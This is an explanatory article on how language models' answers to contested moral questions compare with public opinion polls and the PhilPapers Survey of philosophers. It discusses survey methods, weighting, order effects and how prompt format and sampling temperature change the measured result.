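# How language models' moral views compare with those of the public and of professional philosophers

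## What it means to compare a model's moral views with people's

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer moral questions on which people deeply disagree, such as whether the state may execute murderers or whether it is wrong to eat meat. Researchers give models questions from opinion surveys and compare their answers with people's. The human answers come mostly from large polls of the general public and from the PhilPapers Survey, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers collected their profession's views in 2009 and 2020. Researchers want to find out whether models' answers are closest to ordinary opinion, academic opinion, or the views of people who think that ordinary practice is badly wrong.

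The public and professional philosophers are far apart on capital punishment. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 US adults from July 2026, in which 68% called the death penalty morally justified for a crime like murder and 28% called it morally wrong. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 75.1% of philosophers surveyed accept or lean toward the view that capital punishment is impermissible, while 17.7% accept or lean toward the view that it is permissible.

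Now put the question to a model. Several things can happen:

- It answers "permissible". That places it with the US public and against most philosophers.
- It answers "impermissible". That places it with the philosophers, but also with plenty of other people. In the Pew survey 62% of liberal Democrats oppose the death penalty, as do 46% of adults with a postgraduate degree (against 32% of all adults). So, obviously, do campaigners for abolition. One answer to one question cannot tell these groups apart.
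- It declines, or lists the arguments on each side. This does not put it halfway between the public and the philosophers. It may only follow from the developer's policy on controversial topics.
- It answers differently on different runs. If 70 runs out of 100 come out "permissible", the split looks a lot like the public's, but 100 runs of one program are not 100 people, and it is not obvious that the two percentages mean the same thing.

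Measurements of public opinion also vary by poll and survey method. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 52% of Americans said the death penalty was morally acceptable (Bedard, 2026, *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable*). Pew's telephone surveys in 2019 and 2020 found support 9 to 13 points lower than its online surveys did at about the same time. A model that answered "permissible" on every run would agree with the majority in both the Pew and Gallup polls, but it would be 32 points away from the public on Pew's figure and 48 points away on Gallup's.

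### Base models, assistants and moral stances

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing. The program predicts the next fragment (a word or part of one), and an algorithm compares the prediction with what the writer wrote. The algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the correct fragment a little more probable. Repeating this over the whole collection produces a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text.

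Asking a base model for a moral opinion is odd because the model continues text as some writer might have. Given the words "The death penalty is", it might continue like a newspaper editorial, a law textbook or an angry comment under a video. The range of possible continuations depends on who wrote the training text and on how the prompt begins.

Most people use an assistant, which developers make from a base model by post-training. They show the model examples of good replies, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and adjust it toward answers that score well or fit a set of written principles. The resulting assistant answers questions in a fairly consistent style and refuses some requests. Its answers to moral questions therefore have at least two sources, the text used to train the base model and the developer's later choices, and post-training can make those answers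 differ from the ones the base model would have given.

"Moral stance" here means the answer a model gives to a contested moral question under a stated prompt, without implying that the model believes anything. People still dispute whether models have attitudes such as belief, and *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey article, traces the disagreement to older ones about the nature of language and cognition. Models' answers can be compared with human opinion without settling that dispute. David Freeborn, a philosopher who put the PhilPapers questions to a range of models, takes a similar view in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* Freeborn calls the stances "expressed" and warns against calling them beliefs, because models often play a persona that the prompt suggests and may change their stance under pressure in conversation. Freeborn thinks the stances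 still matter because they come from the kind of conversation in which most people use a model.

The definition includes the words "under a stated prompt" because a model's answers can change with the prompt. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, an interactive demonstration by a US nonprofit, puts the same ethical and political questions to 20 models and shows that one model will answer differently depending on the role it is told to play. The answer format also matters. Many studies use a forced choice, a prompt that requires the model to pick one of the listed answers, and the model may not endorse the answer it picks. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a CivAI scenario about a corrupt and murderous government in which most models chose to overthrow it and take power. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing, which would look like support for inaction if only the choice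 were recorded, but it said that the options were unrealistic and that it was not recommending inaction.

### Four things a model could be near

The reference group is the people whose survey answers a researcher compares with a model's. The question "Does the model agree with people?" can't be answered until someone names that group, and the question could be about at least four different things.

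Majority opinion is what most people in a population say is right or permissible. The population has to be specified because groups can differ. In one Pew survey, US adults as a whole favored the death penalty by about two to one, while Black adults split 49% to 48%. Majority practice is what most people do, whatever they say about it. Philosophers' opinion is what professional philosophers say, which in practice means their answers to the PhilPapers Survey. Reformist opinion is the view that a common and accepted practice is morally wrong and should change.

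Several of these comparisons give different results for eating meat. Most people eat it, while reformers who campaign against it say that doing so is seriously wrong. Philosophers have no majority view. In the 2020 survey, 48.0% accepted or leaned toward eating both meat and other animal products, 26.5% toward vegetarianism and 18.4% toward veganism. Specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, were slightly less favorable to meat, with nearly 49% favoring vegetarianism or veganism. A model that answers "veganism" is therefore close to the reformers but far from majority practice, and it disagrees with most philosophers.

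Models have given different answers about whether to eat animals. In January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, asked five models how they would answer "if you had opinions". GPT-4o chose veganism and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose vegetarianism, while Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 chose omnivorism. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but an answer of omnivorism from any model is hard to interpret. Omnivorism is both what most people practice and the most common single answer among philosophers, so we can't tell from that answer which of the two the model is following.

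A population's moral opinions can differ from its practice. In a 2026 Gallup poll, a record-low 45% of US adults said medical testing on animals is morally acceptable (The Washington Times, 2026). Yet the great majority of Americans use medicines that companies tested on animals. A model that called such testing acceptable would be defending a practice Americans rely on, while disagreeing with the moral opinion that more than half of them give pollsters.

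Public opinion, professional opinion, practice and reformist opinion are not equally easy to measure. Pollsters can sample the public and a profession. Practice has to be measured from other data, and it hardly applies to individuals on some questions, such as capital punishment, because the state carries out executions. Reformist opinion is the hardest to measure because there is no list of reformers to sample from. Who counts as a reformer depends on the practice in question, and people who oppose one practice may well support another.

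### Why agreement with the majority might be a bad sign

Agreement with the public doesn't show that a model's moral views are right, because majorities have a poor record on moral questions. Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on practices that once had wide approval, among them wife-beating, hanging people for homosexuality and plantation slavery. If developers in a slaveholding society had trained a model on their neighbors' writing and had those neighbors rate its answers, it would presumably have called slavery permissible, and its views would have closely matched the public's in a survey. Present-day models learn from present-day people (and from a good deal of older writing), so they could pick up whatever the present majority gets wrong.

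In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Williams (2015) argues that the present majority is very likely getting something badly wrong. Williams counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe when it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), it is large in scale, and much of society shares responsibility for it. Two arguments in the paper suggest that liberal Western societies are probably committing such a catastrophe without knowing it.

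Williams argues by induction that present-day society is probably committing serious wrongs without recognizing them, because nearly every other society has done so. Many of the people responsible were sincere. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they went on keeping slaves and crucifying people. Williams sees no good reason to think that the current generation is the first to have got everything right, especially as its own parents grew up with racial segregation. The argument largely survives the objection that it judges past societies by today's values, which are the very thing in doubt. If today's values are mistaken, then present-day society has moral blind spots, as the argument concludes. If they are correct, then earlier societies had such blind spots, which is the evidence the induction needs.

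The disjunctive argument is that small chances of serious moral error add up across many separate issues. A society could be badly wrong about who has moral standing, how severely to punish, what rich countries owe to the very poor, or what we owe to future people. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice is not catastrophic. The chance that all 15 judgments are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

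That figure assumes the errors are independent. Williams thinks it is conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other, such as punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance that one of them is real would be 15 times 5%, or 75%. But someone's 15 judgments may also all rest on one moral outlook and tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the chance of any error is only 5%. Williams also explicitly assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to be mistaken about. In the PhilPapers Survey, 62.1% of philosophers accept or lean toward that view and 26.1% reject it or lean against it.

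Even if all of this is true, the argument gives very little support to any particular dissent. Williams deliberately does not say which practice is the catastrophic one. If current practice has a 95% chance of being right on each of the 15 issues, a model that agreed with it on all of them would probably be wrong somewhere, but on any single issue it would be 19 times as likely to be right as wrong. It is also unclear which way to depart from the majority. Williams lists possible errors in opposite directions on moral standing alone. If fetuses have a full right to life, the United States tolerates about a million killings a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans and the wrongness of killing scales with consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million of them a year is comparable to killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, the culture is pressuring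 huge numbers of women to take on life-changing burdens for nothing.

Appiah, unlike Williams, tries to identify the practices that later generations are likely to condemn. By Green's account, he offers three signs: the arguments against the practice are already in circulation; its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, and seldom offer a moral case; and the people who benefit from it avoid learning the details. His candidates are the prison system, industrial meat production, the institutional care of the elderly, and the treatment of the environment. The second sign is easy to spot in models' answers. In the LessWrong experiment, for example, Grok-2's explanation for choosing omnivorism cited human biology and culture.

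Appiah's signs are suggestive, but they describe how people behave around a practice, and a practice can have bad defenders without being wrong. The signs also fit too many causes. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* argues that abortion meets Appiah's criteria perfectly but is missing from his list. GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* reports that Appiah saw part of this problem, since it was hard at the time to tell a movement like the abolition of slavery from one like Prohibition, the campaign to ban alcohol. Both had earnest reformers, but most people now think only the abolitionists were right.

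Philosophers are no safer as a standard. They side with reformers who want to abolish capital punishment, but 81.7% of them consider abortion permissible in the ordinary first-trimester case, which puts them at odds with reformers who regard it as mass killing. Philosophers' views therefore can't be equated with those of moral reformers. Bourget and Chalmers decline to present their results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. Williams, who strongly wants moral progress, concedes that ethics has not produced a consensus even among its experts.

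A model's agreement with the public, with philosophers or with reformers does not prove that its answer is correct. The agreement is not even much independent evidence, because models learn partly from philosophers' books and articles, as well as from everyone else's posts and editorials. A model that gives the philosophers' verdict on the death penalty may be doing little more than repeating what they wrote.

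## The surveys of the public and of philosophers

Of the 1,122 philosophers who answered the question on capital punishment, 75.1% rejected it. They saw only the words "capital punishment" and the options "permissible" and "impermissible", with no mention of a crime, a country or a legal system. Pollsters usually ask the public whether they favor the death penalty for murder. A model's apparent distance from either group depends partly on question wording, whom the survey organizers invited and which answers they counted.

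### Who answers the PhilPapers Survey

The first round ran online in November 2009. Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, including 62 in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2013). Most of the departments qualified through their score in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programs. Of those invited, 931 (47.2%) completed the survey, which had 30 questions in random order. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a strong bias toward analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities.

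For the second round, which ran from October 15 to November 16, 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, they invited all regular faculty in departments that had at least four members and offered a bachelor's degree. Elsewhere they invited only philosophers who had published in English, in departments with at least four such people. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) finished the survey, about half the 2009 rate. Of those who finished, 1,004 worked mainly in the United States, 1,430 described their tradition as analytic, and about 20% were women. Studies that compare a model with "philosophers" are therefore mostly comparing it with analytic philosophers who write in English.

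The 2020 survey had 100 questions, about 30 of them on ethics, politics and other questions of value. Everyone received the same 40 main questions and a random 10 of the other 60. They could then answer the remaining 50, and 925 people went through all 100. The questions on the trolley problem and eating animals were among the main 40, so they have more answers than those on abortion and capital punishment, which were among the other 60.

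Labels such as "permissible or impermissible" may be too crude for people who write books on the subject. Bourget and Chalmers defended such labels in the first round, arguing that a fuller description would have forced them to make many more arbitrary choices and introduced new ambiguities. They also expected everyone to report the results using the short labels anyway.

### From raw answers to percentages

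Respondents could "accept" an option or merely "lean toward" it, and the published percentages combine the two, so a firm opponent of the death penalty counts the same as someone slightly inclined against it. Respondents who liked neither option could say, among other things, that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they were undecided.

In 2020, respondents could also judge each option separately and so endorse several. The survey's results site, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, therefore shows two percentages side by side for each option. The inclusive figure counts everyone who endorsed the option, and the exclusive figure leaves out those who also endorsed another.

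The trolley problem shows how the counting works. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. What ought one to do? Of the 1,785 respondents, 49 skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it, and the organizers dropped them from the count. The other 1,736 answered as follows (the head counts follow from the percentages that PhilPeople gives):

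| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, and nothing else | 1,085 | 62.5% |
| Don't switch, and nothing else | 219 | 12.6% |
| A combination of views | 25 | 1.4% |
| An alternative view | 40 | 2.3% |
| The question is too unclear | 89 | 5.1% |
| There is no fact of the matter | 107 | 6.2% |
| Agnostic or undecided | 133 | 7.7% |
| Something else | 38 | 2.2% |

Sixteen of the 25 people with combined views endorsed switching, perhaps alongside something else. Adding them to the 1,085 gives the headline figure of 1,101 people, or 63.4%. Counting combined views the same way raises "don't switch" to 231 people, or 13.3%. The last five rows make up the 23.4% listed as "other" in the published tables. These three figures add up to slightly more than 100% because anyone who endorsed both options counts twice.

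Other ways of counting are just as defensible. Including the 49 dropped respondents lowers support for switching to 61.7%. Counting only the people who picked exactly one of the two options raises it to 83.2% (1,085 of 1,304). The last figure is arguably the fairer comparison for a model under a forced choice, since the model can't be undecided either. A model that chose to switch on every run would be about 37 points above philosophers on the headline figure and 17 points above them on the 83.2% figure.

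Bourget and Chalmers used a separate count to compare 2009 with 2020 because the second survey reached many more departments. They limited the 2020 answers to those from 100 departments similar to the original 99. For each option, they counted only people who endorsed it alone, and they kept skipped answers in the total. On that basis, "switch" fell from 68.2% to 66.2% and "don't switch" rose from 7.6% to 11.9%.

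They measure change by "swing", the shift in an option's support relative to the average option. In 2009 the two options averaged 37.9%, and switching stood 30.3 points above that average. By 2020 it stood 27.2 points above the average, a swing of 3.1 points against switching. This measure keeps a general rise or fall in "other" answers from being mistaken for a change of mind about trolleys.

### Correcting for who took part

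Philosophers who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Bourget and Chalmers checked this by comparing respondents with everyone in their database of invited philosophers. They inferred each person's specialty from publications and guessed gender from first names. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of what exists and the study of knowledge) were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the target population. Women were 0.77 times as common, and specialists in particular traditions, such as Asian or continental philosophy, were 0.51 times as common.

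A survey can correct for a group's underrepresentation by giving its members' answers more weight. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 5% of the respondents, each of its answers counts double. Bourget and Chalmers weighted for specialty and gender together. On the trolley problem, this lowers support for switching from 61.7% to 58.6%, so the overrepresented groups were apparently more likely to favor switching.

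People who volunteered to answer any of the 60 additional questions may also be unusual. To address this, the organizers could look at the respondents who had been randomly assigned a given question among their compulsory 50. Most philosophers called capital punishment impermissible with or without such adjustments. The figure was 72.4% among everyone who saw the question, with skipped answers included in the total, 73.9% among those who had to answer it, and 75.4% after weighting.

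Weighting changed few of the survey's results by more than three points, but it can only correct for traits that the organizers know about. If philosophers with strong political views were more willing to respond, for instance, adjusting for specialty or gender would not fully remove the effect.

### The surveys of the public

The World Values Survey is the broadest of the surveys of the public. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded it in 1981, and national teams now repeat it about every five years. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered more than 60 countries and territories. Its target population is adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship. Interviewers mostly meet people in person, although the American team used the web and telephone.

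The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the project has questioned more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since it began.

Most countries in the seventh wave had to reach an effective sample of 1,200, meaning a sample as precise as 1,200 people drawn at random. The minimum was 1,000 for countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and 1,500 for very large or diverse ones, such as China. These sample sizes suit comparisons between countries, but they aren't proportional to population. If every country supplied only its minimum and the answers were pooled without weighting, Andorra would have two-thirds as much influence as China. Anyone who compares a model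 with humanity as a whole therefore has to decide whether to weight countries by population.

For its moral questions, the World Values Survey gives respondents a card with a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The interviewer reads out 19 items, which range from dodging a fare and cheating on taxes to abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty and a man beating his wife. The scale has no option for "no fact of the matter", and interviewers record "don't know" only if the respondent says it unprompted.

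Researchers often reduce these surveys to two scores per country. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two axes that Inglehart developed with Christian Welzel. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how freely people plan their lives, independent of obligations to their kin.

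The map includes few direct moral judgments, so a model could be placed near Sweden on it and still disagree with most Swedes about euthanasia. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the ten measures behind the map, and only two are judgments about whether something is justifiable (abortion on the first axis and homosexuality on the second). The rest of the first axis comes from the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, and which qualities people want children to learn. The second also draws on happiness, trust in others, willingness to sign petitions, and whether people rank free speech and political participation above order and stable prices.

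The map's makers describe the worldwide shift toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression". A religious conservative would presumably describe it differently, so a model's position in the map's upper right corner is evidence of moral progress only if one already shares the makers' outlook.

The longest record for the United States alone is the General Social Survey, run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. NORC's *What's New in 2024* says the survey has tracked opinion since 1972 and avoids changing its sampling or the wording of old questions, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion. According to CU Anschutz's guide to the data, *General Social Survey (GSS)*, the survey ran every year until 1994 and has run every two years since. The guide says it has used a full probability sample, in which chance alone decides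 who is selected, since 1977.

The survey has kept the same questions but changed how it interviews people. NORC notes that most of the data come from face-to-face interviews, but the 2021 round was conducted mainly on the web because of the pandemic, and the 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed in-person, telephone and web interviews. People may be franker about awkward subjects without an interviewer present, so the change in method could account for part of any shift in moral opinion between 2018 and 2021.

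NORC reports that the main sample in 2024 produced 3,309 completed interviews, with a weighted response rate of 44.6%. An extra sample from NORC's standing panel, people who have agreed to take surveys regularly, had a response rate of 19.5%, or 3.5% after allowing for people who never joined the panel or dropped out. The philosophers' response rate of 23% was about half the main sample's but higher than the panel's by either measure.

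Percentages from the General Social Survey also depend on whether they include people who didn't take a side. According to the survey's entry for its death penalty question, *cappun*, 1,154 people favored executing murderers in 1985, 297 were opposed, 75 didn't know and 8 gave no answer. Support was therefore 75% of everyone asked, or 80% of those who took a side.

Pew Research Center also surveys Americans through a standing panel, and it runs new surveys throughout the year. In 2013 it asked people in 40 countries about eight behaviors, including abortion, gambling and divorce, and let them answer "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" or "not a moral issue". The third answer has no real equivalent in the PhilPapers Survey. Someone who says that gambling is not a moral issue probably means that it is harmless. A philosopher who says that there is no fact of the matter about the trolley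 problem is making a claim about ethics, and may still feel strongly about the problem.

### Why the questions rarely match

Pollsters ask several similar-sounding questions about the death penalty alone. UNC's *Anonymous survey* (2020), a questionnaire for a university course, reprints some of Gallup's. One asks whether people favor the death penalty for murder. Another offers life imprisonment without parole as the alternative. A third asks whether the death penalty is morally acceptable, whether or not it should be legal. Rose Institute (2021) gives Pew's wording, which is close to Gallup's first question but adds options to strongly favor or strongly oppose the penalty.

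| Survey | What people judge | Main answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers Survey | Capital punishment, with no crime named | Permissible, impermissible |
| World Values Survey | Whether the death penalty can be justified | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
| General Social Survey | The death penalty for convicted murderers | Favor, oppose |
| Pew, on policy | The death penalty for convicted murderers | Favor or oppose, strongly or not |
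| Gallup, on morality | The death penalty in general, legal or not | Morally acceptable, morally wrong |

Whether something should be legal is a question about what the state may forbid, and people with identical moral views can disagree about that. A defense lawyer who believes that some murderers deserve to die, but who has watched courts convict innocent people, could call the death penalty morally acceptable and still oppose it as policy. On abortion, people often combine the opposite views, thinking it wrong but also thinking that the law should leave the decision to the woman.

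Answers on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale are hard to convert into the answers used in Bourget and Chalmers's PhilPapers Survey. Someone who would execute only the organizers of a genocide might choose 2 on the scale, because they think capital punishment is almost never justified. The same person could answer "permissible" in the PhilPapers Survey, because they think it is sometimes justified. A researcher who counts only scores of 6 and above as "permissible" would then record the opposite of that answer. The abortion questions are also hard to compare, because the PhilPapers Survey specifies the first trimester and no special circumstances, while the World Values Survey uses only the word "abortion".

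Gallup's *The Bottom Line*, an older summary of American polling, reports that attitudes to the death penalty vary by about 15 to 20 points with the wording of the question. Even two questions about its morality can produce different results. The 2026 Pew survey, which asked about crimes like murder, found that 68% considered the penalty morally justified, while Gallup's moral question, which names no crime, produced a figure of 52% that year. Differences in sampling and method may explain some of the gap, but I expect the mention of murder also matters.

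Philosophers' answers also depend on how a question is worded. About 49% of specialists in normative ethics in the PhilPapers Survey favored vegetarianism or veganism. In earlier work by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and coauthors, 60% of ethicists rated eating meat negatively on a numerical scale. These results are compatible, because someone can think eating meat is somewhat bad without thinking it impermissible.

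A difference of five or ten points between philosophers and the public is weak evidence of a moral disagreement unless both groups answered the same question. The gap on capital punishment is far larger, and no plausible rewording would close it.

### Whether philosophers deserve to be a yardstick

Bourget and Chalmers discuss three reasons for surveying philosophers. The results are of sociological and historical interest, since today's views will be material for future historians. They could also be evidence about philosophical questions, because philosophers have spent years thinking about those questions. And they can correct philosophers' beliefs about their profession, which affect how philosophers argue.

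If philosophers' views were evidence of what is true, they could serve as a standard of correctness for models. Bourget and Chalmers decline to rely on this reason for surveying philosophers, because philosophers arguably converge less over time than scientists do.

The 2020 results do little to remove this doubt. Among philosophers who answered both rounds, support for most views changed by less than two points in 11 years. None of the three main theories of ethics had majority support in 2020. This stability would be reassuring if philosophers had already settled on the right answers, but they can't have done so while they are evenly split.

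When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, they also asked them to predict the results, and the predictions were often badly wrong. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that the "received wisdom" of a field, the views that authors can assume without argument, depends less on what most members believe than on what members think most others believe. Language models are trained on philosophers' writing, not their private opinions, so they may pick up the received wisdom even where a survey would find that most philosophers disagree with it.

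Experiments on order effects pose a sharper challenge to the idea that training makes moral judgment more reliable. In *Expertise in moral reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical cases in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and even changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. These shifts are a problem because the order of two questions has no bearing on the right answer to either.

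The 2020 PhilPapers Survey found the same effect with the trolley problem and the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Excluding "other" answers, 89.2% of philosophers who saw the trolley case first would switch the trolley, compared with 77.5% of those who saw the footbridge case first. (The column headings in one published table reverse these figures, but the accompanying text and a more detailed breakdown fit only this reading.) Nearly all of the difference came from philosophers who would not push the man. Of these, 83.6% would switch if the trolley case came first and 67.1% if it came second.

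A fairly charitable explanation is that someone who has just refused to push one person to their death to save five may notice that switching the trolley also kills one to save five, and refuse again to be consistent. That is reasoning, and arguably what philosophers are trained to do. But someone who met the cases in the opposite order could approve of switching and then, by the same principle, conclude that pushing is fine. Consistency can't be what makes the verdicts reliable, because it leads to different verdicts depending on which case comes first.

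The trolley cases are unusual in showing an order effect. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions where they thought order might matter, and found no significant effect in any after correcting for the number of tests. They then checked all 9,900 ordered pairs on the survey. At the significance threshold they used, about one result would be expected by chance, and they found two, one of which was the trolley effect. Different respondents saw the questions in different orders, so the published percentages average over any order effects.

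Defenders of philosophers can also argue that expertise lies in building and testing arguments over months, and that quick verdicts on puzzle cases are a poor test of it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman partly anticipated this objection in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They made some participants pause and think about other versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on that issue.

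I think this seriously weakens the idea that philosophers' intuitions about unfamiliar dilemmas deserve special trust. It gives much less reason to doubt their views on capital punishment or eating meat, because people have usually heard the main arguments on those issues many times, and a brief pause in an experiment is a poor substitute for years of debate. Still, evidence that those views are stable would not show that they are correct.

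Consulting only the specialists on each question may not give more reliable answers, because their existing views may have led them to specialize in it. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists who chose a side are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may lead people to believe in God, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem arises if people become ethicists because they already care about animals.

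## Getting a moral answer from a model

A pollster asking about the death penalty has to choose the wording and the sample. Someone asking a model the same question also has to decide how the model may reply, how much randomness to allow, how many times to ask, and how to turn the replies into data. These choices can change which reference group the model's answers most resemble.

### From survey item to recorded answer

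Survey questions usually need some rewriting for models, because many ask about the respondent's own life. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. He left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which the models would probably have refused to answer, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". This is sensible, but it changes the question, since someone can think that religion matters a great deal in their own life and much less in human life generally.

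Next the researcher lists the possible answers. Models can favor an option because of its position or label, for example by always picking the answer labeled A. Researchers usually correct for this by reversing the order in half of the runs. This cancels the bias on average but can also hide it, because a model that always picks the first option will split 50–50, just like a model with no steady preference between the two answers. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by checking the results for each order separately.

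The sampling temperature controls how randomly each word is chosen. At temperature 1 the program draws from the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable continuation (greedy decoding). A temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T. Suppose the same model is run at three temperatures, and it gives "permissible" a probability of 60% and "impermissible" 40%, or odds of 1.5. At temperature 1, about 60 runs in 100 produce "permissible". At 0.7, the odds rise to 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.78, and about 64 runs produce it. At 0, all 100 do.

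Repeating the question reduces random error. The 95% margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points with 100 runs and about 6 with 300. In Libovický's tests, estimates of a model's average distance from the public settled after about 100 runs, while comparisons of whole answer distributions needed several hundred. Most earlier studies used one to ten runs. Extra runs can't correct for a badly worded prompt.

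Finally, researchers have to classify the reply, which is harder for a page of argument than for a single letter such as "B". Base models cause a further problem because they may write several more questions after the one they were given. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines how training leads models to follow users' views, removed such outputs by searching for phrases like "Question:".

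### Four ways of asking

In the oldest method, the researcher labels the options A, B and so on, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, without waiting for a written reply. If A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.2, rescaling gives 78% for A and 22% for B from a single query. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this suited older models, which followed instructions too poorly for their written answers to be usable.

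Assistants write usable answers, but they often begin with words like "My answer is". The probabilities of the option letters at the start of the response may then have little to do with the option the model chooses. *My Answer is C* (2024) found such mismatches in assistants, using questions from Pew surveys.

Forced-choice answers are easy to count, but they can make a model appear to have an opinion it doesn't have. A model that would normally set out both sides of the abortion debate has to pick one, and its answer will look the same as that of a model that argues for that side whenever the subject comes up. The format also doesn't record any reasons or reservations.

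With free text, the model answers in its own words and a second model assigns the reply to an option or a point on a scale. This is closer to what users see, but the second model can misread the reply. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) had two models score each reply from −4 to +4 without being told which model had written it. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98, and 97.7% of the pairs were within a point. That rules out careless scoring, but both models could still make the same mistake, such as reading a polite summary of a view as support for it. The study had no human-coded replies to check the scores against.

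Hypothetical prompts, such as the "if you had opinions" wording in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, are meant to get past a model's habit of denying that it has opinions. But the answer alone doesn't show whose opinions the model is reporting. They could be those of an ideal assistant or a typical philosopher.

A milder version gives the model permission to choose. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a comparison of 10 model configurations, found that models usually hedged when asked which jobs are morally best. They gave definite answers when the prompt included "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment." Those answers may be informative, but a user who asks the question without that line will mostly get a hedged answer.

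In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of getting answers from a model, using 10 models, four political surveys and about 32 million answers. To test robustness, they wrote the options out in full or replaced them with letters, and listed them in the original or reverse order. They measured how far a model's answers agreed across these layouts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The largest models scored 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first piece of text, 0.74 under forced choice, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. Models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.23, 0.49 and 0.54 respectively.

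These models were doing silicon sampling, in which each model receives a real person's profile and answers as that person would. The scores may differ for a model that answers without a profile. The probability method would probably have the same weakness there, though, because Ahnert and colleagues attribute it to biases about particular options, such as the letter A.

### How much the setup changes the result

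Libovický compared two prompts, one asking for only a number and the other asking for a step-by-step justification first. Each model answered with both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The study rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured a model's distance from the public as the average squared difference between their mean answers. On that measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

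When a model from the French company Mistral was asked to justify its answers before giving them, its distance from the American public was 0.022 with sampling, so it looked about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. With greedy decoding the distance was 0.188, more than twice that between Germans and Iranians. Without the justification, the distances were 0.041 with sampling and 0.094 with greedy decoding, so asking for one nearly halved the first and doubled the second.

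This is partly because averaging many varied answers tends to give a number near the middle of the scale, where the averages of divided populations also lie, while a single greedy answer can land at one end. The models also had only seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may answer more consistently.

Changing the wording can reveal a different weakness. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and altered a few words in each to change its meaning. In one, a man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" instead did so "to shave him". Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models each rated both versions 10 times.

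The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points from one version to the other, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. Even Centaur's ratings moved by only 1.25, though researchers had trained that model on millions of human responses from psychology experiments.

| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
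|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
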